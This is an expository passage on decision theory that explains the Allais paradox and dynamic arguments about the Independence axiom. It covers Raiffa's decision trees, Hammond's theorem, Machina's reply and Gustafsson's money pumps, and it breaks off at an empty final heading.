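# The money pump for independence: dynamic arguments against Allais-type preferences

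## The Allais choices and Raiffa's decision trees

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under risk. An agent who follows it assigns a number, called a utility, to each possible outcome, multiplies each utility by the outcome's probability, adds up the products and picks the gamble with the highest total. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its first axioms in 1947. Later writers usually derive it from the axioms of Completeness, Transitivity, Continuity and Independence. The most famous objection is to Independence. Roughly, under this axiom, an agent comparing two gambles can ignore any part they share. In a problem that the French economist Maurice Allais devised in 1952, many people make choices that violate the axiom, and decision theorists have disagreed ever since about whether those choices are irrational or the axiom is wrong.

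Some of the best-known arguments against Allais-type preferences are dynamic. Their proponents spread the choice over a series of decisions and chance events, and try to show that an agent with these preferences will abandon its plans or pay for something it could have had free. The sharpest version is the money pump, a series of offers that leads an agent to pay for what it could have kept, even though it knew the whole series in advance. This line of argument begins with the American decision theorist Howard Raiffa, whose two arguments from 1968 use only an urn and a coin.

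### Four gambles

Allais's problem consists of two separate choices, one between L1 and L2 and the other between L3 and L4. The columns below divide the chances in the same way for all four gambles.

| Gamble | 1% | 10% | 89% |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $1M | $1M | $1M |
| L2 | $0 | $5M | $1M |
| L3 | $1M | $1M | $0 |
| L4 | $0 | $5M | $0 |

L1 is a million dollars for sure. L2 is a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of a million and a 1% chance of nothing. L3 is an 11% chance of a million, and L4 is a 10% chance of five million. (Allais's own prizes were 100 million and 500 million francs.) Many people prefer L1 to L2 and L4 to L3, and these are the Allais preferences. L1 appeals because it avoids any risk of ending up with nothing. With L3 or L4, the agent will probably end up with nothing either way, so giving up one percentage point of probability seems worthwhile for a prize five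 times as large.

No assignment of utilities produces both choices. Write u for the utility of an outcome. An expected utility maximizer who prefers L1 to L2 must have

u($1M) > 0.10 u($5M) + 0.89 u($1M) + 0.01 u($0).

Subtracting 0.89 u($1M) from both sides leaves

0.11 u($1M) > 0.10 u($5M) + 0.01 u($0).

The preference for L4 over L3 means that

0.10 u($5M) + 0.90 u($0) > 0.11 u($1M) + 0.89 u($0),

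and subtracting 0.89 u($0) gives

0.10 u($5M) + 0.01 u($0) > 0.11 u($1M),

which is the earlier inequality turned round. The clash does not depend on how cautious the agent is, or on how quickly extra money loses its value, since u can be any function at all.

Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, went back to the 1952 Paris conference on risk and to Allais's writings of the time, and concluded that Allais was arguing about the "rational man" and not the "real man". Economists have mostly treated the paradox instead as an experimental finding about how people behave. Allais claimed that very prudent people choose L1 and L4 and are right to. If Mongin is right, counting how many people make these choices can't show whether the choices are rational, and neither can pointing out that they conflict with expected utility theory, which Allais already knew. A critic needs some independent reason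 to think that the choices are a mistake.

### Where the choices break Independence

The subtraction shows a conflict with expected utility theory as a whole. Tracing it to Independence requires breaking the gambles into parts. Let XpY be the prospect of getting X with probability p and Y otherwise, where X and Y may be gambles themselves. Independence is the condition that mixing X and Y with the same Z at the same probability doesn't change their ranking: for any prospects X, Y and Z and any p strictly between 0 and 1, an agent finds X at least as good as Y if and only if it finds XpZ at least as good as YpZ.

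Now let A be a sure $1M, and let B be a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5M and a 1/11 chance of nothing. With p = 0.11, each Allais gamble is a mixture of A or B with a fixed prize:

- L1 is an 11% chance of A and an 89% chance of $1M.
- L2 is an 11% chance of B and an 89% chance of $1M.
- L3 is an 11% chance of A and an 89% chance of $0.
- L4 is an 11% chance of B and an 89% chance of $0.

L1 has A where L2 has B, and L3 has A where L4 has B. Each pair is otherwise identical. Under Independence, an agent who prefers L1 to L2 must prefer A to B, and one who prefers L4 to L3 must prefer B to A.

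The Allais preferences do not reveal which of A and B the agent would choose if offered only those two, and it might be indifferent between them. They directly violate a weaker condition, which Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, calls Independence for Constant Prospects. Under this condition, replacing one shared part with another should never reverse a preference. The Allais chooser reverses its preference when the shared 89% changes from a million to nothing.

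A second assumption in this rewriting is that a gamble whose prize is another gamble is equivalent to the one-step gamble with the same overall probabilities. Mongin calls this the principle of compound lotteries, and suspects that even the step from a sure million to "an 11% chance of a million and an 89% chance of a million" may not be innocent. An agent who cared about the number of steps could reject this principle and keep Independence. Allais did not take this option, and remarked that some people who choose L1 and L4 are familiar with the probability calculus.

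### Trees, plans and choosers

Independence concerns what an agent would prefer if someone offered it A or B instead of the mixtures, so it doesn't involve time. A decision tree turns this hypothetical choice into one the agent can face later. The tree has choice nodes, usually drawn as squares, where the agent picks a branch, and chance nodes, drawn as circles, where each branch has a stated probability. Every path ends in an outcome.

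A plan specifies what to choose at each choice node that the agent might reach. In a set of lecture handouts, *Notes for: Foundations and Tools for Operations Research and the Management Sciences*, Raiffa gave students a test for whether a plan was complete. Someone acting for them with only the written instructions should never have to come back and ask what to do. Seen from the start of the tree, each plan yields a prospect, so an agent can rank plans by ranking their prospects. An agent is dynamically consistent if, at each later node, it chooses what the plan it ranked highest at the start prescribed.

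Backward induction is a method of choosing in trees. The agent first predicts what it would do at the last choice nodes, then treats those predictions as fixed when it considers the nodes before them, and so on back to the present. Raiffa introduced the idea of working backwards in time with a riddle. A drunkard pays $1 to get into a bar, spends half of his remaining money there and pays $1 to get out. After five rounds of this he is broke. How much did he start with? Counting back from zero, he had $3 before the last round, then $9, $21 and $45 before the earlier ones, and $93 at the beginning. In a decision tree the agent counts back through its own future choices instead of bar bills, and for that it needs some view of how it will choose when it gets there. The usual view is Separability, the principle that choice at a node depends only on what the agent can still reach from it. (The economist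 Mark Machina calls this principle "consequentialism", a word with a different meaning in ethics.)

Agents differ in whether they look ahead. Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* illustrates the difference with an example that Peter Hammond published in 1976. Someone is wondering whether to try an addictive drug. The best course would be to take it for a while and stop before it does harm, the next best never to start, and the worst to become an addict. But anyone who starts will come to prefer carrying on to stopping. A naive chooser doesn't ask whether it will keep to its plan, so it starts, intending to stop, and ends up addicted. A sophisticated chooser sees that it would not stop, so it rules out that plan and picks the best remaining option, which is never to start.

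In this example the drug changes the person's tastes. The claim against Allais choosers is that they can get into the same kind of trouble even though their tastes don't change.

### Raiffa's urn

An agent will draw one ball from an urn that holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. If the ball is orange, the agent gets a consolation prize, Q. If it is white, the agent may choose between A, the sure million, and B, the 10/11 chance of five million. In Lotito's account of the argument, the agent announces at 8:55 what it will choose if the ball is white, draws at 9:00, and, if the ball was white, chooses at 9:05.

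Raiffa asked two questions about this set-up. If the ball is white, should the choice between A and B depend on what Q was? And should the announcement at 8:55 differ from the choice at 9:05? The natural answer to both seems to be no. Once the agent is holding a white ball, it can no longer receive Q, and between the announcement and the choice it learns only that the situation it was planning for has arrived.

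The two trees use the same urn but different consolation prizes, Q. When Q is $1M, announcing A gives the agent the prospect L1 and announcing B gives it L2. When Q is $0, announcing A gives it L3 and announcing B gives it L4. The Allais chooser prefers L1 and L4, so it announces A in the first tree and B in the second. At 9:05, the agent faces the same choice in both trees, between $1M and a 10/11 chance of $5M. If it prefers the million, it will take A in the second tree, where it announced B. If it prefers the gamble, it will take B in the first tree, where it announced A. Either way, its choice differs from its plan in one of the trees.

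The argument does not cover an agent who is exactly indifferent between A and B. Such an agent can carry out both announcements without ever acting against a preference, and the Allais preferences allow this indifference, as noted above. The gap is small, because few people will be indifferent at precisely these odds.

A more serious worry is that breaking a plan is not in itself a loss. In the tree with Q = $0, the agent who prefers the million planned for L4 and in effect receives L3. It has changed its mind, which people often do without being worse off. To turn the change of mind into a loss, someone has to charge for it. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Allais Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, does this with a switch and slightly different gambles. The switch starts at the sure prize. Before the first roll of a die, the agent prefers the risky prize and pays a penny to switch to it.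 The roll keeps the agent in the game, but it now prefers the sure prize again and pays another penny to switch back. It is then two cents poorer, with the switch in its original position.

Only a naive chooser loses those pennies. A sophisticated one foresees that it will want the switch moved back, so it does not pay to move it. In Raiffa's urn, the sophisticated agent who prefers the million knows at 8:55 that it will take A at 9:05 whatever it says now, so it announces A even when Q is $0. Its plan and choice then agree in both trees. As Lotito observes, this agent behaves in the trees just as an expected utility maximizer would, although it still has the Allais preferences over the four gambles. To stay consistent, it settles for L3 when it would rather have had L4, but it does not break a plan or buy the same thing twice.

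### Raiffa's coin

In the other argument, on pages 83 to 85 of Raiffa's 1968 book *Decision Analysis*, a fair coin determines which of Allais's two problems the agent will face. If it lands heads, the agent has L2 and can pay a small fee, say $100, to exchange it for L1. If it lands tails, the agent has L3 and can pay the same fee to exchange it for L4. The Allais chooser prefers L1 to L2 and L4 to L3, presumably by more than $100, so it pays whichever way the coin lands. The argument doesn't involve a choice between A and B, so it works just as well against an agent who is indifferent between them.

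Before the toss, the plan of paying both times gives the agent half a chance of L1 and half a chance of L4. The plan of never paying gives it half a chance of L2 and half a chance of L3. Leaving the fee aside, the outcomes are these, with the contribution from heads first in each sum:

| Plan | $5M | $1M | $0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 on heads, L4 on tails | 0 + 5 = 5% | 50 + 0 = 50% | 0 + 45 = 45% |
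| L2 on heads, L3 on tails | 5 + 0 = 5% | 44.5 + 5.5 = 50% | 0.5 + 44.5 = 45% |

The two plans yield the same prospect, so the agent gains nothing by paying the fees. After paying, it has a 5% chance of $4,999,900, a 50% chance of $999,900 and a 45% chance of losing $100. It could have had the same chances with $100 more in every case.

Both plans contain the same four components at the same probabilities: A, B, the consolation million and the consolation zero. Paying the fee only changes which consolation prize goes with A and which with B, and once a fair coin has mixed the pairs, the pairing doesn't affect the overall probabilities. Gustafsson therefore runs the argument against every Allais-type preference pattern, whatever the prizes and the value of p.

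Gustafsson uses four principles to argue from this that the Allais chooser is irrational. First, an agent that strictly prefers one prospect to another should still prefer it after some small enough loss, so there is a fee the agent will pay. Second, if the outcomes of two prospects can be paired so that each outcome of the first is better than an equally probable outcome of the second, the agent should prefer the first prospect. Third, at any node it might reach, an agent should not follow a plan when it could follow another whose prospect it prefers. Fourth, rational preferences never force an agent to violate a requirement of rationality. The Allais chooser cannot satisfy the third principle, because at each choice node it prefers paying to not paying, but at the start it prefers the plan of never paying to the plan of always paying.

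The pairing principle is the important one because defenders of the Allais preferences can hardly reject it. Cautious and reckless people alike welcome an outcome-by-outcome improvement, so the principle is not a disguised ban on caution, and neither of the Allais preferences conflicts with it. Lara Buchak, who defends those preferences, accepts a stronger principle of the same kind. Raiffa had used similar reasoning in 1961, in a comment on Daniel Ellsberg's paradox about bets with unknown odds, but Gustafsson points out that the earlier version involved no violation of dominance. Without such a violation, the critic can show only that the agent chooses differently at different stages, which is roughly what the urn example had already shown.

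An obvious objection is that the agent cannot be at fault at the start of the tree, because the coin toss comes first and the agent has nothing to decide. Gustafsson replies that a plan covers future choices, and the agent has those before the toss as well as after it. The reply is fair, but the tree is odd because looking ahead does not help the agent. A sophisticated agent can see before the toss that it is going to pay, and can wish that it were not, but it has no earlier move that would prevent this. It would gladly pay a few dollars to bind itself in advance, and Gustafsson's later money pumps exploit that willingness.

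Whether the coin toss is a money pump depends on how one counts the loss. In a note to the 2020 article, Gustafsson said that it becomes one if the fees go to an exploiter. Gustafsson (2022) retracted this in *Money-Pump Arguments*, with good reason. In a money pump the agent ends up worse off whatever happens, but here the agent who pays can end up better off. If the coin lands heads and the 1% event then occurs, that agent has $999,900, and would have had nothing if it had kept L2. The paying agent is worse off only in its overall chances, so the result may seem less damning to someone who thinks that rational agents should also care about what happens in each event.

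Another defence answers both the urn argument and the coin argument by rejecting Separability, which both assume. Separability requires the agent to compare A with B at 9:05 as though there had never been any orange balls, and to compare L1 with L2 after heads as though the coin could not have landed tails. An agent who rejects it can have Allais's preferences without breaking a plan or wasting a fee. It can answer yes to Raiffa's question about Q. Holding a white ball in the tree with Q = $0, it takes the gamble because it has just run an 89% risk of getting nothing, and that risk was part of what it chose when it planned for L4. In the tree with Q = $1M it ran no such risk, so it takes the million. Its choices then match both announcements. With the coin, it keeps to whichever plan it ranked highest before the toss, which is never the plan of paying twice, because never paying is better.

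Anyone who calls this agent irrational needs an argument that closed branches should not affect what it does next. Raiffa uses his questions to invite the reader to agree with this, but he gives no reason for it. In 1988, Hammond tried to derive Independence from a general principle about decision trees. Machina replied a year later that an agent with Allais's preferences has no reason to accept that principle.

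## Hammond's theorem and Machina's reply

As Levi (2012) recounts in *Consequentialism and sequential choice*, the economist Hammond began his 1988 paper with the idea that the value of an act lies in its consequences, which he called an "almost unquestioned hypothesis" of decision theory. He argued that anyone who applies this idea to decision trees must also accept Independence.

### The premises

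The theorem starts from a rule for behaviour, not from preferences. At every choice node of a tree, the rule specifies one or more acceptable moves. Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, also requires the rule to cover every logically possible finite tree whose outcomes come from a given set. A critic can therefore test the rule on any such tree, however contrived.

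Two further conditions connect behaviour in different trees. Under Hammond's consequentialism, if two trees offer the same prospects, acceptable behaviour must lead to the same prospects in both, regardless of how many steps the trees have or whether chance moves before the agent does. In a passage McClennen quotes in *Consequentialist constructions* (1990), Hammond concludes that "the structure of the decision tree must be irrelevant" to the consequences of acceptable behaviour.

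The other condition is consistency in subtrees. When we treat the part of a tree from any node onward as a new problem, the rule must permit the same moves at that node as it did in the original tree.

Hammond uses some terms differently from other writers. His "consistency" is close to what others call Separability, since an agent who treats the rest of the tree as a new problem ignores the branches that have closed. It differs from carrying out a plan because it covers only what the agent does at each node, not what it earlier intended. This is why Hammond (2026), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, can describe dynamic consistency as satisfied "by construction". Machina uses "consequentialism" to mean Separability, so his attack on it is directed at Hammond's consistency condition and does not challenge what Hammond calls consequentialism.

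### Independence from two trees

Let A, B and C be any prospects, and let p be strictly between 0 and 1. In the choice-first tree, the agent chooses between ApC and BpC before the chance event is resolved. In the chance-first tree, which has the same shape as Raiffa's urn, the agent gets C with probability 1 − p and otherwise reaches a node where it chooses between A and B.

1. In the chance-first tree, planning to take A gives the agent the prospect ApC, and planning to take B gives it BpC. The two trees therefore offer the same prospects.
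2. By Hammond's consequentialism, the rule permits A in the chance-first tree if and only if it permits ApC in the choice-first tree.
3. By consistency in subtrees, the rule permits A in the chance-first tree if and only if it permits A in a plain choice between A and B.
4. Therefore the rule permits A against B if and only if it permits ApC against BpC.

We can say that an agent finds one prospect at least as good as another if its rule permits choosing the first when those two are the only options. Under this definition, Step 4 is Independence. Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, give a compact version of the same argument and credit the result to Hammond.

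The probability p must be positive. If it could be zero, ApC and BpC would both be C, and Independence would make the agent indifferent between every A and every B. Hammond excludes zero probabilities from the trees for this reason.

If A is again the sure million and B the gamble on five million, the choice-first tree with p = 0.11 gives the choice between L1 and L2 when C is $1M, and between L3 and L4 when C is $0. In both cases, Step 3 leads back to the same plain choice between A and B, so the rule cannot permit only L1 in one and only L4 in the other. This reasoning also covers an agent who is indifferent between A and B, whom Raiffa's urn argument did not cover. A rule that permits both A and B must permit both L1 and L2, but the Allais chooser finds only L1 acceptable.

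The same premises rule out cyclical preferences, even in trees without chance nodes. Suppose an agent would choose only A from A and B, only B from B and C, and only C from C and A. Offered all three at once, it must find at least one acceptable, say A. Suppose it instead chooses first between taking B immediately and moving on to a choice between A and C. If it moves on, it will take C, so it can never end up with A, even though the tree offers the same three prospects. A parallel argument works if the acceptable option is B or C.

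To derive expected utility, Hammond adds continuity, which requires that an option that remains acceptable as the probabilities approach some limit also be acceptable at the limit. This excludes, for example, an agent who always prefers the lower chance of death, however small the difference, and considers money only to break ties. Such an agent can satisfy Independence, but no ordinary utility function represents its choices. With continuity, the rule must maximize the expected value of some utility function.

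### What the theorem leaves open

An agent who violates the theorem's conditions gets different prospects from trees that offer the same ones, or chooses differently in a subtree than it would if that subtree were the whole problem. Neither violation involves losing money in the theorem, and whether either is irrational depends on how compelling the conditions are. In *Consequentialism and Bayesian Rationality in Normal Form Games*, Hammond conceded that such arguments "do not really justify" Bayesian rationality, which means maximizing expected utility with subjective probabilities. They show only that critics who propose another theory should explain how to use it in a sequence of decisions.

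The theorem also implies completeness, the condition that an agent can rank any two prospects, but almost entirely because it requires the agent's rule to always permit at least one option. Suppose an agent cannot compare two careers and picks one arbitrarily. Its rule permits both, so under the theorem they count as equally good. In a comment on Grilo (2026), *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, an online summary of Hammond's paper, Anthony DiGiovanni makes the related point that complete preferences may represent an agent's behaviour even if the agent does not deliberate with them.

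Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, starts from preferences between pairs of options and uses regret to motivate the theory. He illustrates regret with an example from the statistician Leonard Savage. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio for another $93.85, because the difference seems trifling. He then realizes that if he already owned the car, he would never pay that much for a radio. Hammond uses "regret" to mean a foreseeable mistake of this kind, not bad luck or an unpleasant feeling. Preferences are "prerational" if some rule for behaviour, covering all finite decision trees, can use them to avoid predictably regrettable consequences. Hammond proves that such preferences must be complete, be transitive and satisfy Independence.

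The change is smaller than it looks. According to Hammond's 2026 paper, prerational preferences still require a rule that satisfies the consequentialist hypothesis. Completeness again comes from a stipulation, this time that an agent never has reason to regret every available option. An option counts as regrettable if the agent would prefer the other one in a plain choice between the two. By that standard, an Allais chooser who prefers A in a plain choice, but takes B after facing an 89% risk of getting nothing, makes a regrettable choice. The agent can reply that, because of the earlier risk, it was not facing a plain choice.

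### Risk already borne

In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, Machina (1989) agrees that an agent should carry out its plans, but argues that an agent with Allais preferences can do so. For such an agent, the parts of a gamble do not contribute separately to the gamble's value. A critic who requires the agent to ignore a part once chance has ruled it out is assuming that the parts do contribute separately, which is what the dynamic argument was supposed to prove.

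The alternative is a rule for valuing what remains. Let V(X) be the agent's value for a whole prospect X. Suppose there was a 1 − p chance of C, and C did not occur. The agent now values a continuation X at V(XpC), which still takes C into account even though it can no longer happen. An agent who obeyed Separability would use V(X).

A numerical example shows the difference. Suppose an agent gives $0, $1M and $5M utilities of 0, 1 and 2. To value a gamble, it takes each step up in utility, multiplies it by the square of the probability of getting at least that far, and adds the results. (Economists call formulas of this type rank-dependent.) L1 is then worth 1, and L2 is worth 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901. L3 is worth 0.11² = 0.0121, and L4 is worth 0.10² + 0.10² = 0.02. The agent therefore has the Allais preferences. After the white ball, its two ways of valuing A and B give these figures:

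| Closed branch | V(A) | V(B) | A with the closed branch | B with the closed branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89% chance of $1M | 1 | 1.65 | 1 | 0.9901 |
| 89% chance of $0 | 1 | 1.65 | 0.0121 | 0.02 |

Under Separability, the agent takes B in both trees and breaks its plan in the tree with the million. Under Machina's rule, it takes A in that tree and B in the other, as it planned. An expected utility maximizer would choose the same way under either method, because the closed branch adds the same amount to A's value as to B's.

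In terms of the derivation, Machina's agent accepts step 2 and rejects step 3. It gets the same prospects whether it chooses before or after chance moves, so its behaviour in these trees satisfies Hammond's consequentialism. The sophisticated chooser, who plans around its own later choices, does the opposite. It takes B after the white ball in both trees, as step 3 requires, and so it gets L2 from a tree that also offered L1. (McClennen's resolute chooser behaves like Machina's agent, though McClennen defends it differently.)

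In a phrase that Lotito quotes, Machina holds that a past risk that did not materialize is gone in the sense of "consumed", not in the sense of irrelevant. Similarly, someone who had curry for lunch may reasonably not want it for dinner. But lunch leaves a full stomach, while an 89% chance that did not come up need not have any lasting effect. Machina needs a case in which the past chance still gives the agent a reason.

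Machina's best-known example is a mother with one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent between giving it to Abigail and giving it to Benjamin, but she would rather flip a coin than do either. This violates Independence, which implies that if she is indifferent between two outcomes, a coin flip between them should be no better than either one. She flips, and Benjamin loses. Benjamin points out that she prefers flipping a coin to giving Abigail the treat, and asks her to flip again. She refuses because he has already had his chance.

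Under separability, Benjamin gets his second flip. The mother's options are now to give Abigail the treat or flip again, and she would flip if she faced those options in a new problem. She would also have to flip again the next time Abigail won. Under Machina's rule, she counts the half chance that Benjamin has already had. Giving Abigail the treat then completes a 50–50 lottery, while a second flip would make the whole procedure a 75–25 lottery in Benjamin's favour. Given her original preference, she should refuse the second flip.

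### Writing the past into the outcomes

Hammond can accept the mother's behaviour by describing its consequences differently. In his theory, a consequence can include anything ethically relevant that happens on the way through the tree, and he complains in the 1992 paper that critics overlook how much this allows. So "Abigail gets the treat after a fair flip" and "Abigail gets the treat because her mother picked her" can be different consequences. If the mother prefers the fair one, her choices no longer violate Independence.

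But one can redescribe the Allais outcomes in the same way. Someone who gets nothing from L2 has turned down a sure million, and someone who gets nothing from L4 has not. If these count as different outcomes, expected utility theory permits both Allais choices. With enough ingenuity, one could defend any pattern of choices this way, so Hammond's principle would not rule anything out.

Redescription also makes the proof harder to interpret. The rule has to cover every tree with outcomes from the given set, so "nothing, after turning down a sure million" must appear even in trees where nobody offered a million. If such trees are excluded as impossible, Hammond cannot assume all the trees that the proof needs. Keeping them requires the agent to rank outcomes that could never happen.

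The philosopher John Broome proposed treating outcomes as different only if a rational agent could prefer one to the other. This limit gives the principle some content again, but applying it requires deciding whether it is rational to care about having turned down a sure million, which is roughly what Allais and his critics disagree about. Verbeek (2001), in *Consequentialism, rationality and the relevant description of outcomes*, argues for a stricter limit: a consequentialist can consider only what lies ahead, and so cannot use descriptions that invoke fairness. Because the principle leaves no room for fairness, guilt, disappointment or regret, Verbeek rejects it as a requirement of rationality rather than concluding that the mother is irrational.

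Redescribing the outcomes does not help an agent who cares only about the money in each outcome and still has Allais preferences. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) raises this possibility. The outcomes have no further feature that matters to this agent and could be added to their description. Its preferences depend on how the chances are spread over the whole gamble, so it needs Machina's defence.

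### Does the mother's reason help the Allais chooser?

Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, explain why the mother's first flip still matters. On their view, a chance of getting something can be a benefit in itself. The flip gives each child an equal chance, and the mother would destroy that benefit if she ignored the result.

Bradley and Stefánsson test the idea on a harder case. A decision maker can give a good directly to one person, or toss a coin to decide which of two others gets it, with a small loss to the winner. Once the coin has landed, giving the good to the first person would avoid that loss. They argue that the decision maker should still follow the coin, because switching would take away the chances the toss gave the other two. If the outcomes include only who gets what, following the coin violates Separability. If they also include the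 chances, it violates the spirit of Separability but not the condition itself.

Bradley and Stefánsson think that Allais preferences can be rational, but they reject this defence of them. Suppose an agent chose L1 to avoid the risk of getting nothing, or the regret it would feel if it passed up a sure million and lost. After the white ball is drawn, it can avoid both by taking A, whichever consolation prize it has just missed. The 89% risk it faced earlier doesn't change that. They conclude that this agent should plan to take A in both trees and then do so, while still preferring L4 to L3 when it must choose before any uncertainty is resolved. The agent keeps Separability and sticks to its plans, but gives up the assumption that a plan is worth the same as the corresponding one-step gamble.

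This is a serious objection to Machina, since the common explanations of the Allais preferences don't give the agent a reason to count past risk. Machina's rule fits better if the agent cares about the overall spread of chances for its own sake, as in the numerical example. Such an agent can be consistent, but it owes nothing to anyone like Benjamin, and it is less clear why it should still care about chances that have passed.

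The formula also does not determine how far back the agent should look. Suppose the agent had an 89% chance of a million on Monday but did not win, and on Tuesday it gets an unexpected choice between A and B. It takes A if its decision problem began on Monday and B if it began on Tuesday. One could start from when the agent made its plan, which would exclude the risks of childhood and most of history. But then two agents with the same preferences and the same past could rationally choose differently because only one of them had made a plan, and a supporter of Machina would have to explain why that matters.

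Gul and Lantto look for a compromise. They argue that if past risk matters because missing a prize can be a real loss, it should not affect choice when the agent has lost nothing. Their condition, weak consequentialism, applies when an agent reaches a later node whose options were all available at the start. If one of those options was among the best at the start, choosing it must still be acceptable.

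The rank-dependent agent violates this condition. It gives the same value, 1, to a sure million and to a gamble with about a 71% chance of five million. Suppose it can take the million now or flip a coin. On tails it gets the gamble, and on heads it can choose between the gamble and the million. If it plans to take the million on heads, it faces a half-and-half mixture of the two, which it values at only 0.85, compared with 1 for taking the gamble either way. So if it flips and gets heads, under Machina's rule it must refuse the million, which was as good as anything available at the start and is still on offer. The agent has nothing to be disappointed about, so it is hard to explain the refusal by any loss it has suffered.

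Gul and Lantto prove that weak consequentialism is equivalent to a condition called betweenness for agents who carry out their best plans and whose preferences are continuous and favour better chances of better prizes. Betweenness requires an agent who is indifferent between two prospects to be indifferent between either of them and any mixture of the two. The mother violates it because she prefers the flip to both options it mixes. Gul and Lantto suggest that such examples depend on fairness with an indivisible prize, and may matter less for a theory of individual choice under uncertainty. Betweenness is weaker than Independence, and some Allais preferences satisfy it. An agent with those preferences can satisfy weak consequentialism and carry out its plans, even though it violates the full consistency condition in Hammond's theorem.

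## Gustafsson's money pumps

So far, no argument has shown a sure loss of money for an agent who looks ahead. Gustafsson aims to close that gap in the 2022 book, under strict conditions. The agent must know the whole tree before its first move, and the exploiter must not know anything the agent doesn't, because losing money to someone better informed need not be a sign of irrationality. The agent predicts its own later choices by backward induction. One of its available plans is to refuse every offer. If it ends up with a souring of what that plan would have given it, it has paid for something it could have kept for free. According to Gustafsson's Principle of Unexploitability, a rational agent never does this.

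The best-known money pump fails this test. In a story from 1955, a dean offers an academic a contract as a full professor at $5,000. The academic prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 to this contract, an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant one, and the full professorship to the associate one. The dean charges $20 for each switch, so after three switches the academic has the original contract and $60 less. But an academic who knows that there will be exactly three offers to switch can foresee that taking the second would lead to taking the third. They therefore stop after the first, having paid $20 for a job they prefer to the one they had. One way to exploit an agent with foresight is to collect the fee at the start, as both of Gustafsson's pumps against violations of Independence do.

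### Paying to avoid an offer

Gustafsson's example is an agent that prefers a sure $1M (A) to a half chance of $3M (B), because it doesn't want to risk getting nothing (C). It also prefers a one-third chance of $3M to a two-thirds chance of $1M, since it now risks getting nothing either way. With p = 2/3, this second preference is for BpC over ApC, so the two preferences together violate Independence.

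Suppose the agent holds BpC as a bet on a die that pays $3M on a one or a two. After the roll, the agent will first learn only whether the number is four or lower. If it is, the bet now has a one-half chance of paying $3M, and an exploiter will offer to swap it for a sure $1M. Before the roll, the exploiter offers to cancel this later offer if the agent pays $100.

| Die | Refuse both offers | Refuse to pay, then swap | Pay $100 |
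|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | $3M | $1M | $2,999,900 |
| 3 or 4 | $0 | $1M | –$100 |
| 5 or 6 | $0 | $0 | –$100 |

The agent considers the later choice first. If the number is four or lower, it will take the $1M, because it prefers A to B. Refusing to pay would therefore leave it with a two-thirds chance of $1M. Paying leaves it with a one-third chance of $3M, less $100, which it presumably still prefers. So it pays, and whatever the die shows, it has $100 less than if it had refused both offers.

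The agent has paid to avoid an offer that it could have declined. Unlike a dieter who pays a waiter not to bring the dessert menu, and whose wishes would change when it arrived, this agent has the same preferences throughout. The exploiter risks nothing, because it never has to hand over the million.

The agent with the die doesn't abandon a plan. It loses the $100 because it predicts its own behaviour correctly. This is a counterexample to a common claim, which the online essay *On The Independence Axiom* repeats, that sophisticated choosers are immune to money pumps because they never form a plan that they will later abandon.

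The prediction relies on backward induction, which normally requires an agent to trust that it will act rationally everywhere in the tree, even at nodes it could reach only by acting irrationally. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, call this implausible because someone who has just made an irrational move has some reason to expect another. They avoid the problem by using trees in which every move that backward induction recommends is the agent's last. Paying the $100 is such a move, since only the die roll remains after it.

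In such trees, it is enough to assume that the agent is rational, and trusts its own rationality, at nodes it can reach without an irrational move. The argument needs no assumption about what the agent would do after an irrational move. Suppose that refusing to pay were not irrational. The agent could then reach the later choice without an irrational move, so it would choose rationally there and could count on this before the roll. It would therefore expect to take the million, which makes refusing equivalent to choosing ApC. But it prefers paying to ApC, so refusing would be irrational after all.

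### A pump for the Allais chooser

The die example needs an agent who ranks A and B one way on their own and the opposite way inside a mixture. Let A be the sure million and B the 10/11 chance of $5M from Allais's problem. If the Allais chooser prefers A to B, its preference for L4 over L3 is the reversal. If it prefers B to A, the reversal is its preference for L1 over L2. In either case, the exploiter can give it the mixture it prefers and charge it to avoid a later swap. But the Allais chooser might prefer neither A nor B, and then there is no reversal to exploit.

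An agent who is exactly indifferent between A and B is easy to money-pump. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* suggests adding a small sweetener to one option. With an extra dollar, A becomes better than B, and the agent presumably still prefers L4 to L3 with a dollar added to its prizes. This method does not work on an agent who cannot compare A and B, because they may remain incomparable even with the extra dollar. Gustafsson's second pump, the Constant-Outcomes Money Pump, avoids the comparison.

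It adds an earlier offer to Raiffa's coin toss, where the agent can pay to exchange L2 for L1 on heads and L3 for L4 on tails. Suppose that each exchange costs $200, and that before the toss the exploiter offers to cancel both later offers for $100. The agent knows that if it refuses, it will pay $200 whichever way the coin lands. Its possible results are:

| What the agent does | Prospect before the toss |
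|---|---|
| Refuses every offer | Half L2, half L3 |
| Pays $100 before the toss | Half L2, half L3, less $100 |
| Refuses, then pays after the toss | Half L1, half L4, less $200 |

As Raiffa's argument showed, the two mixtures give the same chances of each prize. The last prospect is therefore the same as the second, except that each outcome is $100 worse. The agent pays the $100 and, however the coin and the gambles turn out, has $100 less than if it had refused everything. In Raiffa's version, the agent who paid was worse off only in its overall chances.

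The payments need not be small. Take the rank-dependent agent from the discussion of Machina, who squares probabilities, and suppose its utility is linear in money for losses and for gains up to $1 million. It would pay nearly $10,000 to have L1 instead of L2, and nearly $8,000 to have L4 instead of L3. An exploiter could set the later fee at $7,000 and collect $6,900 before the toss.

### From the pumps to expected utility

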